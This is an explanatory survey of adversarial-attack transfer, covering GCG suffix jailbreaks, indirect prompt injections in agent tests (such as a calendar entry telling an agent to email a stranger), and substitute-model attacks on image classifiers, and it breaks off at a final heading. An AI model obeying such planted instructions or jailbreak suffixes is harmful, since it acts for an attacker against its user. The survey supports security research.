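# Transfer of adversarial attacks across model sizes and families

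## What it means for an attack to transfer

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is an input built to make the model produce a wrong or forbidden output. The attack transfers when the same input also works on a second model that the attacker never optimised against. Transfer matters most for closed models, which a company runs on its own servers and sells access to. Attackers cannot look inside these models, but they can look inside the many open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download and run.

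In a typical case, described in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) set up Qwen3-4B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba with four billion parameters, as an agent, a program in which the model reads e-mail, calendars or files and acts by calling software tools. In one scenario, a user asks who else is coming to an event, and the agent opens a calendar where an attacker has planted an instruction to send an e-mail to a stranger. The researchers placed 30 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read text) around that instruction and ran an optimiser for 800 steps to search for tokens that would make Qwen3-4B obey. They then showed planted texts that had worked on Qwen3-4B, unaltered, to agents running on four closed commercial models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attack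 transfers if those agents obey it too.

### Attacks, models and access

The oldest term in the field is "adversarial example", which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as an input that closely resembles an ordinary one but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker has chosen. The standard example is a photograph with noise too faint for a person to notice. Image classifiers were where researchers first saw such inputs fool networks other than the one they were made on.

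Someone attacking a language model usually wants text or actions from it rather than a wrong label. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse, and the attacker is normally the user. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an AI agent reads, meant to make the agent act for the attacker, and the user is the victim. (This is *indirect* prompt injection. In the direct kind, the attacker types the overriding instruction into the conversation.) NIST attributes the weakness to the design of language models, which receive data and instructions through the same channel.

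Jailbreaks and injections also differ in what counts as success. A jailbreak produces text, and a person or program has to judge whether it really complies with the request. An injection often causes an event that can be checked directly. AgentDojo, the test environment that Hofer and colleagues used, inspects the mailbox or bank account afterwards to see whether the e-mail was sent or the money moved.

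A transfer attack involves two models. The attacker optimises the attack on the surrogate, a model they can inspect, and then uses the attack against the target. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) defines a transfer attack in these terms. Other papers call the surrogate the source, substitute or proxy model. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share an architecture and much of their training data, such as the Qwen3 models.

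An attacker can have one of three levels of access to the target. With white-box access, the attacker sees the target's weights and gradients (a gradient measures how a small change in the input would change the output). With black-box access, the attacker can only send queries and read the replies. With no-box access, the attacker has no contact with the target before using the attack.

Papers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. NIST reserves "white-box" for an attacker who also knows the training data. Developers often publish a model's weights but not its training data, so most work on downloaded language models would count as "grey-box" under NIST's wording. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020) uses "no-box" for attacks on deep neural networks (DNNs) in which the attacker never queries the target. In *Adversarial Example Games* (2020), Bose,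 Gidel and colleagues specify that such an attacker still knows the general class of models the target belongs to, has some data resembling the target's training data, and can train a representative model of that class. They also note that earlier papers call much the same setting "black-box transfer". "Black-box" in a title can therefore mean that the attacker sent the target thousands of queries or none.

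In one test in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried a small set of finished attacks on the target one at a time until one worked. They optimised the attacks without the target but used it to choose among them, so the test did not measure transfer alone. Someone who plants an injection in a stranger's inbox may not be able to try again if the first attack fails.

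### How GCG works

The same work by Zou and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which became the standard white-box method and is the optimiser used in the opening case. The original GCG leaves the user's request unchanged and appends an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that usually means nothing to a person. The suffix starts as filler, and GCG improves it one token at a time.

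The method needs a number that says how good a suffix is. One could measure how likely the model is to produce some particular harmful answer, but that would fix a single wording where many would do, and it would tie the suffix to a single request. GCG instead rewards an affirmative opening, the first few words of a reply that agrees to the request. If x is the request, s the suffix and y the affirmative opening, the loss to be made small is

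L(s) = −log p(y | x, s),

where p(y | x, s) is the probability that the model begins its reply with y. That probability is a product, with one factor for each token of y given everything before it. The reasoning is that a language model writes each token in the light of the ones already written, so a reply that has begun by agreeing will probably carry on and deliver. The opening also has to restate the request. If the goal were only a word of assent, the search could succeed with a suffix that made the model drop the request and agree to something harmless.

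Making L small is difficult because text is discrete. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly, but can only keep a token or swap it for another. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) reports vocabularies of roughly 30,000 to 150,000 tokens for the models it tested. For a 20-token suffix, that means roughly 600,000 to 3 million possible single-token swaps at every step, far too many to try them all.

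GCG uses gradients to narrow the list. It represents the token at each position as a vector with a one in the place of the current token and zeros everywhere else. It then runs a single backward pass through the network, the same computation used in training, to estimate how much the loss would fall if each token in the vocabulary were placed at each position. Zou and colleagues kept the 256 most promising tokens for each position, which leaves about 5,000 candidate swaps for a 20-token suffix.

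These estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and swapping a whole token is a large one. So GCG draws a random sample of the candidates (512 in the original experiments), runs each altered suffix through the model to get its true loss, and keeps the one with the lowest loss as the starting point for the next step. The search is greedy because it takes the best sampled swap at each step without planning ahead. Zou and colleagues repeated the cycle 500 times. An older method, AutoPrompt, worked almost identically but chose one position in advance at each step and tested swaps only there, whereas GCG samples swaps from all positions.

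To make a suffix work more widely, attackers optimise it against the sum of several losses. Zou and colleagues optimised a single suffix over 25 harmful requests, adding each new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. They also summed losses over several surrogate models: the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of the open chat model Vicuna and, in one run, two sizes of a second open model, Guanaco. The hope is that a suffix optimised against several models will depend less on the quirks of any one. Adding the gradients is straightforward only if the models divide text into tokens in the same way.

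GCG requires the model's weights because its backward pass runs through every layer of the network, and companies that sell access to a model do not offer that. Hofer and colleagues also ran a variant that proposes swaps at random instead of using the gradient, but it still has to compute the loss, which requires the exact probability of a reply that the model may never give. In their threat model, a closed service returns only text, so GCG cannot run on GPT-5. It can run on Qwen3-4B, but what it finds there is useful against GPT-5 only if it transfers.

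Ehghaghi and colleagues start from the same limitation. For their transfer experiment, they treated an open model, Qwen3-8B, as if it were closed. That makes the experiment easy to repeat, but a model run on its own lacks any filters that a company may put around a commercial one.

### Attacks in ordinary language

Many attacks on language models are readable prose. People write some of them by hand, such as a role for the model to play, a fake system notice, or a bill with the attacker's payment details. Other language models write the rest. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), an attacker model proposes a prompt, receives the target's reply and an assessment of it, and rewrites the prompt. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) extends this to a branching search, in which the attacker model writes several variants of each promising attempt, an evaluator model scores the target's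 responses, and the program discards the weakest branches and continues from the rest. Hofer and colleagues ran TAP alongside GCG, with GPT-5 as the attacker model.

GCG and PAIR use computing power very differently. Ehghaghi and colleagues count a single GCG step as 128 trial runs of the model, a gradient computation equivalent to about three more, an answer from the target and a judge's reading of that answer. They count a PAIR step as one answer from the target, one rewrite by the attacker model and one reading by the judge.

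The larger difference for transfer is that PAIR, TAP and human attackers need only queries, so they can attack a closed model directly. They can use transfer as a shortcut, whereas GCG needs it to attack a closed model at all. A readable attack can also be developed on one closed model and then transferred to another, in which case the first model is the source of the attack but not a surrogate in the strict sense.

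*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that produced the largest collection of such attacks among the works discussed here. The security company Gray Swan ran it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants wrote injections against 13 models whose names the organisers had hidden. In most scenarios, an injection had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of its final reply to the user. The organisers then replayed 2,679 of the successful injections on all 13 models and two others.

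One might expect readable attacks to transfer better than GCG suffixes, because a suffix is fitted to the numerical details of particular surrogates, while a forged bill relies on a meaning that any competent model can read. A result about one kind need not hold for the other, which is a reason to keep them separate when comparing experiments.

### Prompts, sizes and families

"Transfer" covers three different things, and papers do not always say which they mean.

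An attack can carry over from one prompt to another on the same model. Zou and colleagues tested their suffixes on harmful requests that were not used in the optimisation. Hofer and colleagues ran a similar test on agents, optimising injections on office work, banking and team chat tasks and then testing them on travel booking, a domain they had held out. NIST calls such attacks "universal" and reserves "transferable" for attacks that affect other models. The distinction matters because a suffix can work across prompts on the surrogate model it was optimised on but fail on every other model.

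An attack can also carry over to a larger or smaller model of the same family. Hofer and colleagues replayed their Qwen3-4B injections on Qwen3-32B and on two models with 235 billion parameters. Models in the same family can differ in more than size. The two largest are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their weights for each token, and one of them reasons at length before it answers.

Finally, an attack can transfer from one family to another, such as from Qwen to GPT, Claude or Gemini. Attackers of closed models usually need this kind of transfer, because companies that keep their best models closed rarely publish the weights of a smaller model from the same family. Models from different families can still share training material. For example, Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, so a suffix that transfers from Vicuna to a GPT model has moved between developers,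 but not between models with unrelated training material.

### Three views of when attacks transfer

Zou and colleagues were the first to claim, for language models, that an attacker can use a small open model as a surrogate for a closed one, searching for attacks on a downloaded model and then using them on a commercial one. Gupta and colleagues defend this claim for attacks made in the input text, and Ehghaghi and colleagues add that a small surrogate lowers the attacker's computing costs.

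Hofer and colleagues think that attacks rarely transfer from one model family to another. They consider differences in architecture and training the main barrier, more than differences in size.

Dziemian and colleagues argue that attacks transfer mainly from robust models to weaker ones. They suggest this is because attacks that overcome good safety training exploit flaws many models share, while weaker models can be fooled by simple tricks that better-defended models resist.

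The family view and the robustness view both predict the failure in the opening case, because GPT-5 comes from a different developer than Qwen3-4B and is presumably also harder to break. To distinguish the two views, researchers could take an attack found on a well-defended model and try it on a weaker model from another developer. The attack should fail if the family view is right and work if the robustness view is right. The comparison would also have to use only one kind of attack, since Hofer and colleagues argue from GCG suffixes and Dziemian and colleagues from human-written text.

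## Attacking an unseen image classifier through a substitute model

Researchers knew about transfer in image classifiers a decade before Zou and colleagues used it against chatbots. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* that adversarial examples made for one network often fooled others, which they called "cross-generalization". According to *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), this held across different architectures and even networks trained on separate data. But Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* that Szegedy's team tested transfer only on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

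*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples to networks behaving too much like linear functions. If the examples came instead from each network overfitting in its own way, two networks should not share them. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts each of n pixels by a small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the total moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. In an image with many pixels, this change is large even though no pixel has changed by more than ε.

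The same reasoning led them to the fast gradient sign method, an attack that needs little computation because it calculates the gradient of the network's loss only once. It then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε at 0.25, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits.

If networks trained on one task all resemble the same linear classifier, attacks should transfer between them, because a step needs only to point roughly the right way. The networks should also make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues built attacks on a deep network and tested them on a linear classifier and on a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is much less linear. When both models in a pair were wrong, the linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network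 did so 54.3% of the time. They concluded that linearity explains a significant part of transfer but not all of it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later gave evidence against the premise that networks are close to linear, reporting that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many separate linear pieces of the network, and more of them than a path in a random direction does.

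Goodfellow and colleagues also found an asymmetry that bears on the robustness view. They compared a single pair of small networks, one ordinary and one adversarially trained (trained on attacked images so that it resists them). Attacks built on the ordinary network caused a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained one, while attacks built on the adversarially trained network caused a 40.9% error rate on the ordinary one.

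### Training the substitute

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) made transfer a practical attack. The attacker can send images to the target but receives only a label for each, not probabilities. The attacker also lacks a large set of labelled images, so they train a surrogate, which the paper calls a substitute, on images labelled by the target.

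The procedure starts with a few images of roughly the right kind, such as ten of each digit. The attacker asks the target to label them, picks an architecture that suits the task and trains a first, poor substitute on the answers. Improving it takes more labelled images, and each label costs a query, so the choice of images matters. (Adding random noise to the starting images did not work; substitutes trained that way failed to learn.) For each image x, Papernot and colleagues computed how the substitute's score for the target's label changes with each pixel, and then moved every pixel a fixed step in the direction of increase:

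x_new = x + λ · sign(J(x)),

where J(x) is the vector of those rates of change and λ was 0.1. The new points lie in directions where the substitute's output is changing, which is where more labels do most to locate the target's decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of images where one label gives way to another. Adding the new images to the old ones doubles the set. The attacker has the target label the additions, retrains the substitute and repeats. After several rounds the attacker runs the fast gradient sign method on the substitute and sends the results to the target.

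For the first test, the researchers uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind, an online service that trained a classifier automatically and revealed neither its architecture nor its weights. The classifier labelled 94.97% of held-out digits correctly. The researchers then drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, doubled the set six times to get 6,400 labelled images, and trained a substitute on them. The substitute was only 67% accurate, yet MetaMind's classifier misclassified 78.72% of the attack images made with it at ε = 0.3. Starting from 150 MNIST test images instead raised the misclassification rate to 84.24%.

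They repeated the attack on classifiers they had trained through Amazon's and Google's services, using either a deep network or logistic regression (a linear classifier) as the substitute. The table gives the share of 10,000 attack images each classifier got wrong, again at ε = 0.3.

| Queries used | Amazon, deep-network substitute | Amazon, logistic-regression substitute | Google, deep-network substitute | Google, logistic-regression substitute |
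|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 2,000, with refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

The refinements were to extend only a random sample of the images in later rounds and to reverse the sign of the step occasionally. Amazon's documentation indicated that its classifier was a logistic regression. This probably explains why the logistic regression substitute did so much better with 800 queries, an advantage that disappeared with 6,400.

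These rates are less alarming than they look. The attacked models were digit classifiers the researchers had commissioned themselves, not products in use. The Amazon and Google classifiers were each about 92% accurate, so about 8 percentage points of each rate would have been errors without any attack. A perturbation of 0.3 is almost a third of the range from black to white, which leaves a digit readable but is much stronger than faint noise.

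Papernot and colleagues also conclude that the substitute's architecture matters little, but their results are less clear. At ε = 0.4, attacks made with nine substitutes for one target had transfer rates from 43% to 76%. The best substitute had the same architecture as the target, and the three worst had no convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns. The gap mostly closed when the changes to the image were larger. A substitute's accuracy was a poor predictor of how well its attacks transferred. In a test on traffic signs, attacks from a substitute that was 60% accurate transferred at least as well as attacks from two that were 71% accurate. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), by three of the same researchers, found that deep networks and logistic regression could both serve as substitutes for every type of classifier studied except decision trees.

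An attack built on a substitute could succeed more often than one built on the target's own gradients. One target, adversarially trained on small perturbations, misclassified 38.54% of images built on a substitute but only 10.12% of those built on its own gradients. The training had made the target's gradients less useful to an attacker without moving its decision boundaries much. Training on larger perturbations cut the substitute attack's success rate to 1.31%.

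A substitute trained on the target's answers learns to imitate the target, much as Vicuna learned to imitate ChatGPT. High transfer between such a substitute and its target is weak evidence of how well attacks transfer between models that different developers trained independently.

### Any wrong label, or a chosen one

Liu and colleagues tested networks with no such link. They downloaded five networks that others had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Three were ResNets of different sizes, and the other two, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, had different designs. They used 100 photographs that all five networks labelled correctly.

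An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label the attacker chose beforehand. Images optimised on one network for an untargeted attack fooled each of the other networks on 61% to 95% of the photographs. Images optimised for a targeted attack got the chosen label every time from the network they were built for, but only 0% to 4% of the time from the others.

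Even untargeted attacks needed a sizeable change to the image to transfer. Liu and colleagues measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the images that transferred had a distortion of about 23. At a distortion between 1.2 and 1.6, the attacks always fooled the network they were built against, but the other networks labelled 84% to 100% of the images correctly. The amount of distortion alone does not explain the success at 23, because random noise of about that strength left the networks 67% to 86% accurate.

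Plots of the labels around one photograph suggest why targeted attacks transfer so poorly. Liu and colleagues took a flat slice through the space of images, with VGG-16's gradient as one axis, and coloured each point by the label a network gave it. The region with the correct label had nearly the same outline for all five networks. Further out, the networks disagreed about which wrong label applied, and none assigned more than 21 of the 1,000 labels in the slice. An attacker who only needs to leave the correct region can therefore rely on its shared outline, but a particular wrong region is often somewhere else in the next model's slice or missing from it.

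Their remedy was to attack several surrogates at once. The optimiser searches for an image x* that minimises

−log( Σ αᵢ pᵢ(y* | x*) ),

where pᵢ(y* | x*) is the probability that surrogate i gives to the chosen label y*, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. Liu and colleagues built images on four networks and tested them on the fifth. The fifth network now gave the chosen label for 11% to 46% of the images, against at most 5% for attacks on a single surrogate at a similar distortion. Untargeted attacks became almost perfect: the fifth network labelled no more than 6% of the images correctly, although the distortion had fallen to about 17.

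Targeted attacks succeeded more often when the surrogates included networks from the held-out network's family. When the held-out network was a ResNet, two of its four surrogates were also ResNets, and the success rates were 38%, 43% and 46%. The rates were 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet, which had no surrogates from their own families. In untargeted attacks using single surrogates, however, images built on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 about as often (83%) as images built on the two larger ResNets did (79% and 82%). Shared architecture may therefore matter mainly when the attacker needs a specific result.

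Liu and colleagues also tested their adversarial images on Clarifai.com, a commercial classification service with unknown training data and its own set of labels. They built the images without querying the service. Of the targeted images built on VGG-16 alone, 57% received labels unrelated to the picture, and 2% received labels close to the chosen one. For images built on four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. The researchers judged the labels by eye, on 100 images of each kind. Still, Clarifai was a better test of the threat than the digit classifiers because it was a real closed service.

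Attacks on language models resemble targeted attacks on image classifiers, because they must produce a particular action or answer rather than any error. High transfer rates for untargeted image attacks are therefore weak evidence that GCG suffixes will transfer. The gain from using several surrogates, as Zou and colleagues also did, is a more relevant precedent.

### How much of a step survives the move

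Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived how much of an attack's effect should carry over. They assume that the change to the image is small enough, or the target smooth enough, for the target's loss to be roughly linear around the original image. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss and ĝ the gradient of the surrogate's. The attacker cannot see g, so takes a step of length e along ĝ. The target's loss then rises by

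e · ‖g‖ · cos θ,

where ‖g‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with white-box access would step along g itself. The cosine would then be 1 and the rise e · ‖g‖, the most that a step of that length can achieve.

If the target model's gradient has length 2 and its loss must rise by 1 before the label changes, an attacker with white-box access can succeed with a step of length 0.5, since 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the substitute's gradient has a cosine of 0.2 with the target's, a step of the same length along the substitute's gradient raises the target's loss by only 0.2. The attacker then needs a step five times as long, of length 2.5. Whether a step that large is usable depends on how much change a person or a filter would notice.

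A target with large gradients is easy to attack from any surrogate, and the cosine in the formula measures how good a particular surrogate is for that target. Demontis and colleagues add a third quantity, which is how much the surrogate's loss at the attack point would vary if someone retrained the surrogate on a fresh sample of the same data. If the surrogate's loss has many local optima, an optimiser can settle on one that exists only in that trained model.

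Model complexity, meaning how closely a model can fit its training data, has opposite effects on the target and the surrogate. A simple target has small gradients and resists attack, while a simple surrogate has a smooth loss, and attacks built on it tend to transfer better. The experiments controlled complexity mostly through regularisation, a penalty during training that keeps a model smooth. One experiment, on handwritten 8s and 9s, trained the surrogate and target on separate sets of 5,900 images and compared a strongly and a weakly regularised version of each type of classifier. According to the paper, complexity is comparable only between models trained with the same algorithm, so the result does not show that a small language model makes a better surrogate than a large one.

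Alignment explains the evidence from experiments on MNIST well. Papernot and colleagues compared the signs of the substitute's and the target's gradients pixel by pixel and found them strongly correlated, especially at the pixels that matter for telling digits apart. Attacks from substitutes whose signs agreed less with the target's also transferred less. However, the researchers had trained those substitutes to imitate the target.

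Liu and colleagues measured the cosines between the gradients of ImageNet networks and got averages from 0.01 to 0.04. Random directions in a space of about 150,000 pixel values would typically have a cosine near 0.003, so the gradients are more closely aligned than chance would predict. Still, at a cosine of 0.02, a step along one network's gradient should keep only a fiftieth of its effect on another network. Yet a single step of this kind, at a distortion of about 23, left the other networks correct on only 7% to 25% of the photographs.

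The size of the distortion explains part of the gap. A distortion of 23 is 15 to 19 times larger than that of the attacks that fooled only their own network, so the attacker in effect compensated for poor alignment by making larger changes. But Liu and colleagues' plots show that the loss is no longer linear over such a distance, so the formula becomes unreliable. A low cosine at the original image does not rule out transfer when the attacker can make large changes.

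### Shared regions and shared features

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, studied the whole region of successful attacks around an image rather than one direction. They first proved that up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions, or the number of pixels if that is smaller, can all have a cosine of at least α with the gradient. If a cosine of 0.2 is enough for an attack, there can be 25 such directions. The more directions one model's region covers, the more likely it is to overlap with another model's.

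They then counted the directions on MNIST. For two simple, fully connected networks, they found an average of 44 perpendicular attack directions on the surrogate, of which about 25 also worked on the target. Random steps of the same length within the space these directions span fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89%. For two convolutional networks, they found about 15 directions on the surrogate and 2 on the target, but random steps within the space still fooled the target 63% of the time. *PubDef* (2023) later tested 264 attacks on each of three images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and found some evidence that attacks built on robustly trained models lie in a space of few dimensions.

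Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries. Along an attack direction, the surrogate's boundary was on average 1.64 from the original image, and the target's was another 0.32 away. The attacks moved images by up to 5, enough to cross both. When the target was adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63, which was still too small to stop transfer. These distances also help explain Liu and colleagues' results, because an attack that only just crosses the surrogate's boundary will often stop short of the target's, while a larger one crosses both. Tramèr and others later built a defence, ensemble adversarial training, that uses attacks generated on other models.

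Two experiments by Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the data leads separately trained models to draw their boundaries close together. In the first, they attacked models without a surrogate. They took the average 3 and the average 7 in MNIST and shifted each digit slightly towards the other average. Accuracy fell from 99% to 43% on a deep network and from almost 100% to 76% on a convolutional one. In the second, they eliminated transfer between a linear and a quadratic classifier that had shared over 60% of their attacks on these digits. They added a pattern to two central pixels that identified the digit perfectly but that only the quadratic classifier could use. Each classifier remained easy to fool, but neither one's attacks worked on the other. This shows that two accurate but vulnerable models need not share attacks if they rely on different features.

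*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers a general theory of why attacks transfer between models. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, meaning that it helps predict the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst permitted small change to every image. Many features are useful but not robust. They predict the label in ordinary photographs, but people cannot see them and a small change reverses them. Training optimizes a classifier only for accuracy, so the classifier learns these features along with visible ones such as ears and tails. Two models trained on similar data tend to learn the same non-robust features, so an attack that reverses those features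 works on both.

Ilyas and colleagues' main experiment tested whether adversarial changes carry real information about the classes. They gave each photograph in CIFAR-10 a randomly chosen new label and altered it slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it that label. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be altered to be classified as a cat and then labelled a cat. Most of the resulting set looks mislabelled to a person. Yet a new network trained on it correctly labelled 63.3% of unaltered test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a stricter version, the new labels followed a fixed rule, such as dogs always becoming cats, so that the visible content consistently matched the wrong class. A network trained on this version still labelled 43.7% of the test photographs correctly. The new networks could not have learned anything about real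 cats from the changes if those changes were just noise peculiar to the first network.

There is less evidence for the link to transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a dataset of this kind, built with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from it, the more often attacks on the ResNet-50 transferred to ordinary networks of that architecture. The theory predicts this correlation, but the experiment covered only five architectures.

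Ilyas and colleagues also accept that there is another kind of adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran built examples designed not to transfer, and a network could not learn a good classifier from them. An optimiser with full access to a surrogate may find either kind, and the surrogate's loss cannot be used to tell them apart. Attacking several surrogates should favour the kind that transfers.

The poor transfer of targeted attacks is the hardest fact for the theory to explain. If the altered dog image really carries features of cats, other networks should classify it as a cat, not just fail to classify it as a dog. On ImageNet, they mostly did not. When the attack was a gradient step built on VGG-16, two networks fooled by the same image agreed on the wrong label only 13% to 35% of the time. That is far above chance with a thousand labels, so the networks must share something, but it is far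 below the 84.6% agreement that Goodfellow and colleagues found between a deep network and a linear one on ten digits. Most likely, models share many fragile features but weight them differently, so an attack can reliably weaken the evidence for the right answer but seldom builds enough evidence for a particular wrong one.

### Surrogate risk and the transfer gap

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies learning theory to the attacker's problem by treating the unknown target as a random draw from a distribution of possible models. The target risk of an attack is its expected loss over that distribution, where a lower loss means a more successful attack. The surrogate risk is its expected loss over the distribution that the surrogates come from. The transfer gap is the target risk minus the surrogate risk.

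Each part has its own bound. The surrogate risk depends on how well the attack does on the available surrogates and how flat the loss is around the attack. If the loss stays low when the attack or the model changes slightly, the attack is less likely to be on one of the bumps that Demontis and colleagues described. The gap depends on how much the distribution of surrogates differs from the distribution of targets. Zheng and colleagues count only differences that affect the attack, so two models can differ greatly in other ways without widening the gap.

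Standard generalisation bounds can mislead when applied to transfer, with surrogates as the training sample and the target as a test case, because they assume that both come from the same distribution. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a ResNet-50 surrogate and a vision transformer target, which differ so much in architecture and training method that the assumption fails even when their training data is identical.

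The paper's method looks for flat solutions over a deliberately varied set of surrogates, and it outperformed 23 earlier attacks on two image collections. The theory is less help to someone attacking a particular closed model, because they can measure the surrogate risk but not the gap, which depends on a model they cannot inspect. Adding another surrogate from a family already in the set may improve the estimate of surrogate risk while barely changing the gap.

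## The case that small open models can stand in for closed ones

An attacker cannot measure the transfer gap to a closed model in advance, but can send it finished attacks and count how many work. Zou and colleagues did this with commercial chatbots in July 2023, and the case for open surrogates starts from their results. The case does not require most attacks to transfer, because an attacker who can make many cheap attempts may be content with a success rate of a few per cent, as long as the surrogate is free to download and small enough to run.

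### The suffixes of 2023

Zou and colleagues made three suffixes with GCG, two on the pair of Vicuna models and one on those plus Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-13B. They then attached the suffixes to 388 new harmful requests and counted a success whenever the model made a reasonable attempt to comply. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Sent to the model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
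|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With the better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| With the Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| With four suffixes tried in turn | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The fourth suffix in the last row joins the other three. The rates for Google's PaLM 2 are somewhat generous, because the researchers drew eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. The third row is the cleanest measure of transfer, since it covers a single suffix with no choice among alternatives. That suffix came from four small models and got GPT-3.5 to comply with almost half of the requests and GPT-4 with more than a quarter. It worked even though some of the targets split text into tokens differently from the surrogates, and so received a different token sequence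 from the one GCG had built.

Fitting the surrogates more closely did not always help. In the run with four surrogates, success on the closed models rose during the first half of the optimisation and then fell, while the loss on the surrogates flattened out. Zou and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting. Demontis and colleagues gave the same explanation for poor transfer from image classifiers with bumpy losses.

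Claude 2 complied with only 2.1% of the requests, even after four attempts at each. Zou and colleagues suggested that the high rates on the GPT models might be misleading, because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs and is in some sense a distilled copy of GPT-3.5. Earlier research on images found that attacks transfer better between distilled models than between independent ones. If they are right, Claude 2 looks robust partly because nobody had a distilled copy of it to attack. Another possible reason is that a filter in Claude's chat interface seemed to block some requests before they reached the model, though the API had no such filter.

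The distillation conjecture fits the high success rate on GPT-3.5, but it does not explain why the attacks also succeeded so often on Claude 1 and PaLM 2, which came from other developers. Zou and colleagues proposed to test the conjecture by distilling Claude and attacking the copy. They took a step toward this by optimising suffixes on Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs. Those suffixes had the highest average success across a group of black-box targets, but the average does not show whether they did better on Claude in particular.

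Some attacks did transfer to Claude, despite its low rate. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) describes suffixes developed on GPT-4 using the token probabilities that OpenAI's service then revealed. Combined with a handwritten prompt, these suffixes transferred to Claude models. On Claude 2.0, the success rate ranged from 2% to 100%, depending on the number of restarts and on whether the handwritten prompt was split between the system message and the user's message. However, the suffixes were developed on a closed commercial model, so these results do not show that a small open model would have been good enough.

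### What became of suffixes

Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attack before publishing it, and expected the published examples to stop working. Blocking a known string is easy, so it is more useful to test whether newly optimised suffixes still transfer.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025) made new adversarial suffixes with a faster optimiser than GCG. Their method holds a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each of 20 positions. At every step, it shifts all these probabilities towards tokens that lower the loss, then reads off the most probable token at each position. They built the suffixes on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B and tested them on other models with 200 requests from four collections. A reply counted as harmful only if both automatic judges agreed that it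 was.

They give figures for only one closed model, GPT-3.5, from the generation OpenAI introduced with ChatGPT in 2022. It complied with 21% of requests with suffixes built on Llama 2 and 20% of those with suffixes built on Vicuna. If Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's replies were a large advantage, the second figure should be clearly higher. The result is evidence against the conjecture, but it is weak because the optimiser, the judges and the version of Vicuna all differed from those of 2023.

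Biswas and colleagues report only "limited success" on GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Claude, and give no numbers. They suggest that newer safety training or newer architectures resist transferred attacks. The poor results that Hofer and colleagues had with optimised injections on GPT-5 are consistent with this.

Results on the open models also raise doubt about what the rates measure. Mistral-7B complied with 47% of requests with Llama 2 suffixes and 49% of those with Vicuna suffixes. Yet the same optimiser succeeded on only 20.5% of requests when aimed directly at Llama 2 and 31.5% when aimed directly at Vicuna. The target's weakness seems to matter more here than the choice of surrogate. Mistral may have complied with many of these requests without any suffix, but the study gives no baseline to check this.

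### Images that closed models misread

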